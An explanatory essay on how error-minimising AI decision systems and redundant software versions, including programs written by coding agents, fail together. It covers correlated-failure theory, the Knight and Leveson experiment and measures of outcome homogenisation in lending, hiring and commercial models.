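# Redundancy, diversity and optimisation in deployed AI decision systems

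## The claim that error-avoiding AI makes institutions fragile

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to choose which patients to see first. These are learned decision systems, meaning models fitted to data, usually records of past cases, whose output makes or shapes decisions. Most ethical debate about them has concerned bias and trustworthiness. In *A blindspot of AI ethics*, Loi and van der Plas (2020) instead argued that systems with short-term objectives, optimised to avoid error, do damage once most organisations rely on them, because society then loses the variety that lets it recover from rare events and sometimes benefit from them.

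The main example for this claim is the restaurant market, which comes from the writer Nassim Taleb. Most new restaurants soon close, and most of their owners are too confident. Each closure wastes somebody's savings, but the failures show others what works, and the market as a whole keeps adapting to new tastes and ingredients. If investors backed only restaurants that looked likely to succeed based on past data, they would waste less money, but the occasional restaurant whose success nobody could have predicted would never open.

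Taleb adds the condition that one owner's failure must not hurt others. A failed restaurant mostly meets this condition but a failed bank does not, so the restaurant example applies poorly to banking.

Loi and van der Plas also imagine a manager at Atari, the video-game company, who has just interviewed the young Steve Jobs. The manager likes him, but software fitted to the personality traits of past high achievers ranks him below every previous candidate, so the manager turns him down, and Jobs moves to India and becomes a spiritual guru. The story proves little. They start from a known success and remove it, without counting the strange candidates whom managers hire on instinct and regret, or those whom managers reject without any software. The paper is only a few pages long and offers no data. It also deals mainly with rare, unexpected benefits that institutions might miss. Whether institutions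 recover from damage is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### How engineers fit a model to past cases

Suppose a lender has records of n past loans. For loan i it holds a description xᵢ (income, debts, years in the job) and an outcome yᵢ (repaid or not). A model f turns a description into a prediction. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a wrong prediction is: in the simplest version, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A computer then adjusts f to make the average loss on the past loans as small as it can:

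(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Engineers test the model on loans they kept out of the fitting, because it can fit the quirks of its examples and still do badly on new ones.

An average gives rare cases little weight. Suppose 50 of 10,000 past loans are from a year when a large local employer closed. Getting all 50 wrong adds only half a percentage point to a model's average error rate, and a slightly larger improvement on the ordinary loans outweighs that. The check on held-out loans will not reveal the weakness if those loans come from the same ordinary years. This is one way over-optimisation happens, which means tuning so closely to a measured objective or to expected conditions that results worsen when the measure is misleading or the conditions change.

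The formula has no term for whether other lenders make the same mistake on the same day, or for what the lender might learn by accepting an applicant it would normally refuse.

### Redundancy, diversity and resilience in a group of lenders

A shock is a sudden change in conditions, or the loss of a component, outside what a system's builders planned and tuned for. An example is the closure of a paper mill in a region with ten lenders, where the mill employs a large share of the borrowers.

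The region has redundancy if more than one lender can make the same loan, so that a borrower whose bank fails can go to another. It has diversity if the lenders differ in how they do the job. Diversity protects borrowers only if it makes the lenders fail on different occasions. If all ten lenders use one credit score that treats mill wages as safe income, they all misjudge the same people at once. This is a joint failure, and also a common-cause failure because it comes from something the lenders share. Lenders that use the same score, or scores with shared parts, form a monoculture. A polyculture, in which lenders use separately built systems, may still misjudge the mill workers if every model was fitted to the same prosperous decade. Response diversity, a difference in how lenders with the same function react to the same disturbance, helps most here. For example, a lender that looks at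 savings may keep lending while one that looks at wages pulls back. A single lender can also add variety by using an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one decision.

A lender is robust if its results change little when the mill closes. It is resilient if it absorbs the shock, keeps its essential lending going and then recovers or adapts. A fallback may help, such as loan officers who take over when the credit score stops working. Machine learning engineers often use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean that a model copes with new test data and with errors in its training data. Loi and van der Plas complain that calls for robust AI come to mean only this.

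Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, describe the course of a shock with four numbers. Output starts at W₀, falls to λW₀ over a time τ₁, then reaches ΛW₀ after a recovery time τ₂. If the region's lending drops from 100 million a month to 60 million within three months, and climbs back to 95 million over the following year, then λ is 0.6 and Λ is 0.95. A Λ above 1 would mean the shock left the region better off.

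Taleb calls something antifragile if it gains, on balance, from variability and disorder. A single lucky recovery is not enough to qualify. An antifragile lender might make many small loans to unusual applicants. Most of the loans would lose a little money, but a few would reveal good customers whom nobody else serves, and there would be more of these customers in hard times. The lender would be exploring, which means choosing an option that looks worse now to learn whether it is better.

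Kovalenko and Sornette reject the concept of antifragility. Their test case is the put option, a contract that pays its holder when the price of an asset falls. The holder gains from a crash only if the seller can pay. By 2008 the insurer AIG had sold so much similar protection on mortgage investments that its capital could not cover the claims. They conclude that systems labelled "antifragile" profit from particular disturbances and remain exposed to others. They add that many of Taleb's examples, such as artisans, produce much less than their supposedly fragile rivals, in this case industry. The objection defeats antifragility as a general property, but a system can still benefit from a particular kind of shock. Because a lender can gain from local unemployment and still fail in a run on deposits, anyone who calls it antifragile has to specify the shock.

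Resilience can mean the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, or the ability to absorb change and persist. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) called the first stability and the second resilience. He used the spruce-fir forests of eastern Canada as an example of a system that is very unstable but resilient. Outbreaks of an insect, the spruce budworm, kill great numbers of fir trees, but they also stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, which allows the forest to persist.

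*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave the two concepts their current names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to a steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before different processes take control and it becomes a different kind of system. For a ball in a valley, engineering resilience concerns how fast the ball rolls back to the bottom, and ecological resilience concerns how hard a push would send it over the ridge. The ten lenders' loan approvals might return to normal within weeks of every small downturn, yet a large downturn might close the branches for good and leave the region to moneylenders even after jobs return.

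Raising a system's short-term productivity can reduce its capacity to absorb shocks. Holling's clearest case is the semi-arid grassland of east and south Africa, where wild herds grazed in short, intense bursts. This kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses, which survive drought, and leafier grasses, which grow faster but do not survive it. When ranchers switched to steady, moderate grazing by cattle, the land became more productive for a while and the leafier grasses took over. A drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the pasture into woody shrub.

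Holling also looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals flourish even though they hold their temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. This tight control does reduce the range of internal temperatures they can survive, to about 20 degrees centigrade, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded animals on land. They flourish anyway because their temperature is regulated by five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat, none of them especially efficient. By analogy, a lender could safely keep close control of its default rate if it backed up its main way of judging borrowers with several rough ones.

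### The five premises

Loi and van der Plas present their claim as a single thought. To support the conclusion that learned decision systems weaken institutions, it needs five premises:

1. Institutions adopt learned decision systems widely and fit them to short-term measures of error.
2. Each institution then tries fewer things whose outcome it cannot predict.
3. Institutions come to make the same mistakes, because their systems share data, suppliers or methods.
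4. Institutions cut backups and slack, such as spare staff, reserves and older procedures, because these look wasteful on an ordinary day.
5. Recovery from a shock depends on the experiments, differences and backups that have gone.

The paper asserts that these systems are spreading, that experiment is being lost and that recovery depends on unplanned variety. It says little about shared mistakes and hardly anything about backups, so the case for backups has to come from elsewhere. Kovalenko and Sornette make part of that case. They observe that resilience requires reserves, excess capacity and alternative supply chains, while firms that rely on just-in-time delivery and keep cutting costs have reason to remove all three.

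The premises can also fail separately. Ten lenders might all stop experimenting but still make mistakes on different applicants, because each has fitted a model to its own customers. The region would miss new kinds of business but would probably survive the mill's closure. Or all ten might use the same score, but each make a few loans to applicants it rejects. They would keep learning but would still lose money together. The last premise may be false even if the others hold. A national bank or a government guarantee may restore lending after the mill closes, in which case the loss of local variety matters less than claimed.

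### Ecosystems and civilisation

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, extend the worry beyond banks and employers to farming, forestry and fisheries, where they counted 339 companies developing sensors, robots and machine-learning analysis. They list the trade-off between efficiency and resilience among five systemic risks. Part of the mechanism is the same as for the lender. A model built on past ecological conditions may fail as the climate shifts, and a model suited to a large farm with plenty of data may give a small farm bad advice. They also searched 186 statements of principles for responsible AI and found that environmental concerns appear far less often than transparency or bias, which supports Loi and van der Plas's claim of a "blindspot" in at least this domain. The count of companies shows that the technology is spreading,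 but not that any farm or forest has become less resilient.

That gap remains. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) include weakened resilience of societies and ecosystems among the effects of AI, and acknowledge that quantification is uncertain. They base their assessment on a narrative literature review and six expert interviews, which they offer only as illustration.

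Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* presents the most far-reaching version of the claim. It builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some future invention may devastate civilisation by default. Manheim proposes that no such invention is necessary, because if technological development continues indefinitely, useful and individually harmless technologies will accumulate and make civilisation so fragile that a shock sufficient for complete collapse becomes nearly certain.

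The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a system needs all N of its components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N).

If a system needs all of its hundred components to work, and each fails independently one time in a hundred, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of failing. Backups would lower that chance, but Manheim thinks that they tend to disappear. For example, a dairy farm that once ordered its feed on paper now depends on remote software, and may be unable to feed its cows when the servers go down. In an ecosystem, many different species can fill the same role, whereas an engineer's backup is usually a near copy of the original and shares its faults.

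Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false: that in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communication, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the expense of resilience; that growth never produces enough abundance to make safety cheap; and that fragility stays hard to spot. Collapse further requires that nobody can go back to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up unnoticed, and that failures spread or coincide when they do occur. Manheim supports these conditions with examples but does not estimate their probabilities. Learned systems play only a small part in the argument, as one of the remote services a modern farm relies on. The claim about banks and hospitals is easier to believe because it does not require civilisation to collapse.

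### Whether the fault lies in learning from data

An obvious reply is that the argument does not depend on machine learning. A model minimises whatever loss its owner chooses, and an owner who cares about rare events or about learning can choose a different one. Loi and van der Plas concede much of this. They say they have no argument against AI as such, and that some machine-learning methods favour exploration. They blame short-sighted markets and an ethics too focused on preventing harm.

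Holling's cases strongly support the reply, because the pursuit of steady output was enough to cause the same damage without any learned model. In the 1950s and 1960s, forest managers in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to control the budworm. The spraying protected the pulp industry and mills expanded, but moderate infestation weakened trees over ever larger areas. In the late 1970s, an inventory in New Brunswick showed too little wood for the existing mills. The crisis led to a new law and a more flexible forest policy, which counts against the idea that such decline is inevitable.

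The reply leaves much of the problem in place. If incentives are at fault, the risk depends on which objectives institutions choose, and on whether learned systems let them pursue a narrow objective more cheaply and uniformly than managers with spreadsheets and spray planes could. Better intentions at one institution may not be enough either. Manheim describes resilience as a public good, because a firm can lose no more than its own existence while its failure also harms others, so it spends less on safety than everyone together would want. A lender that rewrites its loss function to count its own rare disasters still has no reason to count those it would share with the other nine lenders.

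## When backup components fail together

Backups would greatly reduce the 63 per cent failure rate in Manheim's example, provided they fail independently. If each of the hundred components has a twin that can do the same job, both members of a pair fail only one time in 10,000, and the whole system fails about 1 per cent of the time. In general, when any one of n components can do a job alone and each fails independently with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is

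p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, a third component brings the figure down to one in a million.

This formula applies to a system that works as long as any one of its components works. Salako and Strigini (2013) call this a one-out-of-N system and contrast it with a voted system, which needs a majority of its components to be right. A borrower who can try several banks has a one-out-of-N system, while an ensemble of credit models that follows the majority is a voted system. A vote among three components fails when at least two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in 10,000 when p is 1 per cent. Voting gives less protection than a one-out-of-N system, but nobody has to know in advance which component is right.

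### Failures with a shared cause

Reliability engineers often allow for joint failure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, such as a power cut, and that the rest happen independently. The probability that all n components fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Extra components shrink the right-hand term but leave βp untouched. With p at 1 per cent, the model gives these numbers of joint failures per million uses:

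| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two components | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

Even when only 1 per cent of component failures have a shared cause, shared causes account for half of system failures in a pair and nearly all of them in a trio. Adding a fourth component then barely reduces the system's failure rate, while halving β roughly halves it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a real example, an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

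β is an input to the model. The model does not explain why components built by different people would share a fault, which is the main question for software.

### Why separate development is not enough

A program does not wear out, but it can have design faults, and a second copy is no protection against them because it mishandles the same inputs. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, is meant to protect against such faults. Several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, as Knight and Leveson describe, engineers were using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

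Separate teams can make the same mistakes, despite the hope that they would not. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), of NASA, showed why. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version would fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input on which half the versions would fail has a θ of 0.5. The derivation then takes four steps.

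1. Pick one programmer at random. The chance that this programmer's version fails on input x is θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs the system meets in use, the chance of failure is p = E[θ], where E means the average.
2. Pick two programmers separately. On a particular input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one programmer has no influence on the choice of the other.
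3. Average this over all inputs. The chance that both versions fail on the same input is E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The result is

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The extra term is the variance of difficulty, which cannot be negative and is zero only if all inputs that arise are equally difficult. Versions drawn from the same population therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers worked separately.

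Suppose that 2 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the other 98 per cent cause no failures. Each version then fails 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. The actual rate is 50 times as high, at 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 per cent. The difference of 0.49 percentage points is the variance in the probability of failure across inputs.

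Majority voting would not reduce failures here. Each version has an even chance of failing on a hard input, so a majority of any odd number of versions does too, and the voted system fails 1 per cent of the time, just like a single version. Voting can also increase failures. If 1.25 per cent of inputs each caused 80 per cent of versions to fail, a single version would still fail 1 per cent of the time, but a vote among three would fail 1.12 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of inputs each caused 20 per cent of versions to fail, the vote would cut failures to about 0.5 per cent. A single version's error rate is the same in all three cases, so it is not enough to determine whether a backup is worth having.

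Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model of software failure for using a single correlation number to represent shared errors, since the chance of a shared error is likely to vary from one input to another. The same objection applies to β. An engineer who estimates β from ordinary use could badly underestimate joint failure when hard inputs become common. For the ten lenders, this could happen when many laid-off mill workers apply for loans.

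### How different methods can beat independence

The Eckhardt and Lee result assumes that all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Let θ_A(x) be the proportion of programmers using method A whose versions fail on input x, and θ_B(x) the proportion for method B. The same steps as before give

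P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance measures whether the two methods find the same inputs difficult. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one set of inputs, 2 per cent of the total, defeats half of the versions written with method A and none written with method B, and a separate 2 per cent does the reverse, each version still fails 1 per cent of the time but a mixed pair never fails together. Independence would predict one joint failure in 10,000 uses.

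A pair with one version from each method is also a fairly safe choice. Both versions fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because the product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. The mixed pair can still do worse than the better of those two. The theory gives less guidance for voted systems. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for dividing methods among three voting versions that did not rely on conditions nobody can check in practice.

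In practice, it is hard to find a method that works well where the existing one does poorly. A loan officer who has heard rumours about the mill might be a useful backup for a credit score, even if she makes more mistakes than the score in an ordinary year. A second credit score that another team fitted to the same repayment records probably has the same weaknesses as the first.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

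Eckhardt and Lee noted that they had little data for estimating θ. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar echoes, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each was given a different set of tests so that the screening would not filter out shared faults.

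Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of a program, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. They ran each version on one million random test cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference, or if it crashed.

The 27 programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Surprisingly, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

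To judge whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson calculated from each version's own failure rate how often no version would fail and how often exactly one would, if failures were independent. What remains is the probability, P, that two or more fail. Their paper does not print the number of joint failures this implies, but the blog Shape of Code, in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), puts it at 127, about a tenth of what they observed. With K for the observed number and n for the number of tests, the test statistic is

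z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. The value was 100.51.

The pattern of faults fits the idea that some inputs are harder for everyone. About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities, so sharing a university does not explain the overlap. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found most difficult.

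Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and said the result might not extend to others. They said N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but did not say that it fails to work. They advised against using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles: John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Around the start of 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

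The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In a UCLA study with six versions in six programming languages, developers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input, as many had in their own programs. They could find no statistical test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, with Kelly among its researchers, which ran such a test and also rejected independence. Their reply succeeds, because programs with few identical faults can still often fail together.

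Critics also complained that students had written the programs casually and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing beforehand and that the 200 tests were only a screen for entry to the experiment. The versions failed 0.07 per cent of the time on average, a lower rate than those published for the earlier UCLA experiments. That answers the charge of poor quality, but it leaves open whether a stricter process would have reduced the overlap. Knight and Leveson cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Testers may well overlook the same cases that programmers do.

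The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and the UCLA specification was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA document was long because it specified algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

Joseph also questioned what counts as failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voted system as failing whenever most of its versions failed, even if the wrong answers were all different and the voter would detect that it had no majority. They replied that a system with no answer has still failed to do its job. Who is right depends on what can be done when the versions disagree. The Gothenburg signals could turn red and stop the trains, so a visible disagreement was much better than an agreed mistake. The same is true of a lender that can pass a disputed application to a loan officer.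 Eckhardt and Lee took the stricter view because they were considering critical functions with no safe state to fall back on.

Lyu later took part in an experiment that gives the critics some support. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) studied 34 versions of an aircraft navigation program written by teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong. The teams used the same application as the NASA study but a more mature specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests. Only four versions failed in 100,000 further tests. There were 57 joint failures, compared with about 63 expected from the four versions' failure rates if they had failed independently.

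The total masks departures from independence in opposite directions. One pair of versions failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected under independence. Another pair never failed together, although about 17 joint failures were expected. The evidence is thin because only four versions failed, but it suggests that a stable specification and heavy testing can remove much of the excess in joint failures.

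### How much several versions still help

A backup is less useful when component failures are dependent, but it can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalysed the Knight and Leveson data and found that a vote among three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version, averaged over all possible trios. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

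For the Hong Kong programs, Cai and colleagues claimed that three-version voting gave a 900- to 20,000-fold improvement. That range depends on a counting mistake. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each failing pair belonged to only one trio, when it belongs to 32. After correction, the simple average gives an improvement of about 460-fold, which is still far better than the Knight and Leveson figure and close to what independent failures would give.

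Les Hatton, a software engineer, argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are a better buy than one excellent version, and that the advantage grows as the versions become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues found that whether it grows depends on the data. When they removed the worst of the Knight and Leveson versions one by one, the benefit of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold. In the NASA data, the benefit ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on how many of the navigation system's sensors had failed, and it tended to be smaller where single versions were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether the benefit will rise or fall. A buyer choosing between a second system and a better first one has to measure how much the systems' failures overlap, which takes a very long time when failures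 are rare.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical work because it was expensive to pay several teams to write the same program. A language model can write another version for very little money, and in 2026 two groups tested whether such versions make good backups for each other.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million test cases, 27 of the 48 never failed, but the others produced 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

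Changing the programming language or the agent did not prevent the overlap. Among pairs of versions written in different languages where both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle through all three, which is often larger.

Voting still helped on average. Across all 17,296 possible trios, the mean was 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for single versions. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting did little to prevent failures caused by the shared mistake. About 68 per cent of trios never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions, while the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

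The Eckhardt and Lee model fits these numbers well. Suppose that about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, which agrees with Ron and colleagues' failure counts. Then θ is about 0.375 on those inputs, and about 32 per cent of trios should be bad because at least two of their three versions fail on them. The observed share of bad trios was 31.5 per cent.

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their result is evidence that voting guards against an unusually bad version when nobody knows which one that is. It is weaker evidence that voting beats carefully selecting a single version, because more than half of the single versions had no failures for voting to remove. All of the evidence comes from one small program.

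In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. Voting among three versions achieved 43 per cent of the possible improvement, and voting among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the versions came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent.

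The choice of model mattered most, the programming language somewhat, and the style of instruction hardly at all. The pair of models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 per cent of the possible improvement with three versions and 69 per cent with five, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent of its problems completely, and its most reliable combination with another model solved 97 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the single model, because an engineer with a new task may not know which model will be best.

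Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that even failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how its contents were arranged. The researchers left out the largest models of the time, and the stronger models in their sample overlapped less with the others, so a combination of newer models might do better. Their findings don't establish how far deployed models share errors in other kinds of work.

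The backup programs were least independent on unusual inputs, where an engineer would most need them. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits, the share rose to 72 per cent and the typical overlap was also stronger.

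## How often deployed models make the same mistakes

People depend on the decision models used by different banks, employers and hospitals as backups for one another, although nobody designed them for that purpose. For example, an applicant rejected by one employer may try another. Like programs written by separate teams, the models may fail on the same cases. Researchers have measured how often they do, but disagree about how much of the overlap is due to faults in the models.

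### The failure matrix

A failure matrix has one row for each person and one column for each decision-maker. A cell is 1 if that decision-maker failed that person and 0 if not. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, meaning that every decision-maker failed that person.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates, where each company wrongly rejects two. The companies may all reject the same two candidates, or each may reject a different pair:

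| Candidates | Same pair: A | B | C | Different pairs: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every company has an error rate of 20 per cent in both cases, so an auditor who checked the companies one at a time would find no difference. But in the first case two excellent candidates have no job, and in the second everyone has at least two companies to choose from.

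Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this difference into a measure of homogenisation. If decision-maker j fails a share fⱼ of people, then

H = (share of people whom all k decision-makers fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

The denominator is the rate of systemic failure expected if the decision-makers failed people independently. An H of 1 means the observed rate matches the expected rate, and a higher H means that every decision-maker fails the same people more often than expected. In the example, the expected rate is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If the companies all reject the same pair, the observed rate is 20 per cent and H is 25. If they reject different pairs, H is 0. Differences in difficulty can push H above 1 without any other link between the systems, as Eckhardt and Lee's variance term implies.

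What counts as a failure depends on the setting. When a model labels photographs that have a known correct label, a failure is a wrong label. Hiring rarely has an agreed right answer, so researchers count rejections as failures, including those a well-informed employer would also have made.

### Shared parts and commercial systems

Bommasani and colleagues used H to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised homogenisation. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups would miss part of it.

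Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Outcomes were consistently more alike when developers left the foundation model unchanged and fitted only a simple layer on top than when they adjusted the whole model. So two institutions that build on the same foundation model won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

Toups and colleagues moved on to products that companies were selling. They used an audit, covering 2020 to 2022, of nine commercial systems from suppliers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems did three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Each task had three competing systems and three or four test sets, eleven in all. On every test set, all three systems failed together more often than independence predicts. Four of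 the test sets show how much the size of the excess varies (the last two columns follow from the published error rates):

| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, observed | All three fail, if independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
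| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

H is highest for the spoken commands, where joint failure is rarest. Independent failures by three accurate systems would almost never coincide, so even a small overlap gives a very large ratio. H is therefore a poor guide to how many people a set of systems harms. A more practical measure is the chance that the other two systems also fail when the best one does, which is about 53 per cent for the spoken commands, 59 per cent for the digits and 67 per cent for the faces. In each case, trying both competitors would help fewer than half of the people whom the best system failed.

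Better models did little to reduce systemic failure. When a system improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors but, on average, only 10 per cent of the errors it corrected. In one instance, Amazon's text system corrected 303 errors on one test set, and none were cases that both competitors had failed.

Human experts also share mistakes. Toups and colleagues also compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images. Within each group, members tended to be right or wrong on the same images, and this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. The models' outcomes were more alike on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' were about equally alike across skin tones. Replacing several doctors with several models might therefore make joint failure less common overall but more unequal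 across skin tones.

### Four million job applications

The commercial audit used real products on test data, so nobody lost anything when all three systems failed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants. Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. By May 2023, over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from HireVue. The study's data come from another vendor, pymetrics, and cover 3,372,132 people who sent 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

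Pymetrics asks applicants to play 12 or 16 short computer games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it fits a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". About 42 per cent of applications received this result, which Bommasani and colleagues count as a rejection. They did not see employers' final decisions, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to go back to people the software had screened out.

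Employers' decisions can coincide for two reasons. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score from both. More often the models differed but used the same information, because twelve of the games were common to all positions and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. One bad session could therefore hurt someone's applications to several employers.

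Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent (roughly 3,600) were not recommended for any of them. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, the figure was 4 per cent (about 21 people), which is less reliable because the group is so small. Most applicants (84 per cent) applied only once, so the data cannot show whether another pymetrics model would have treated them the same way.

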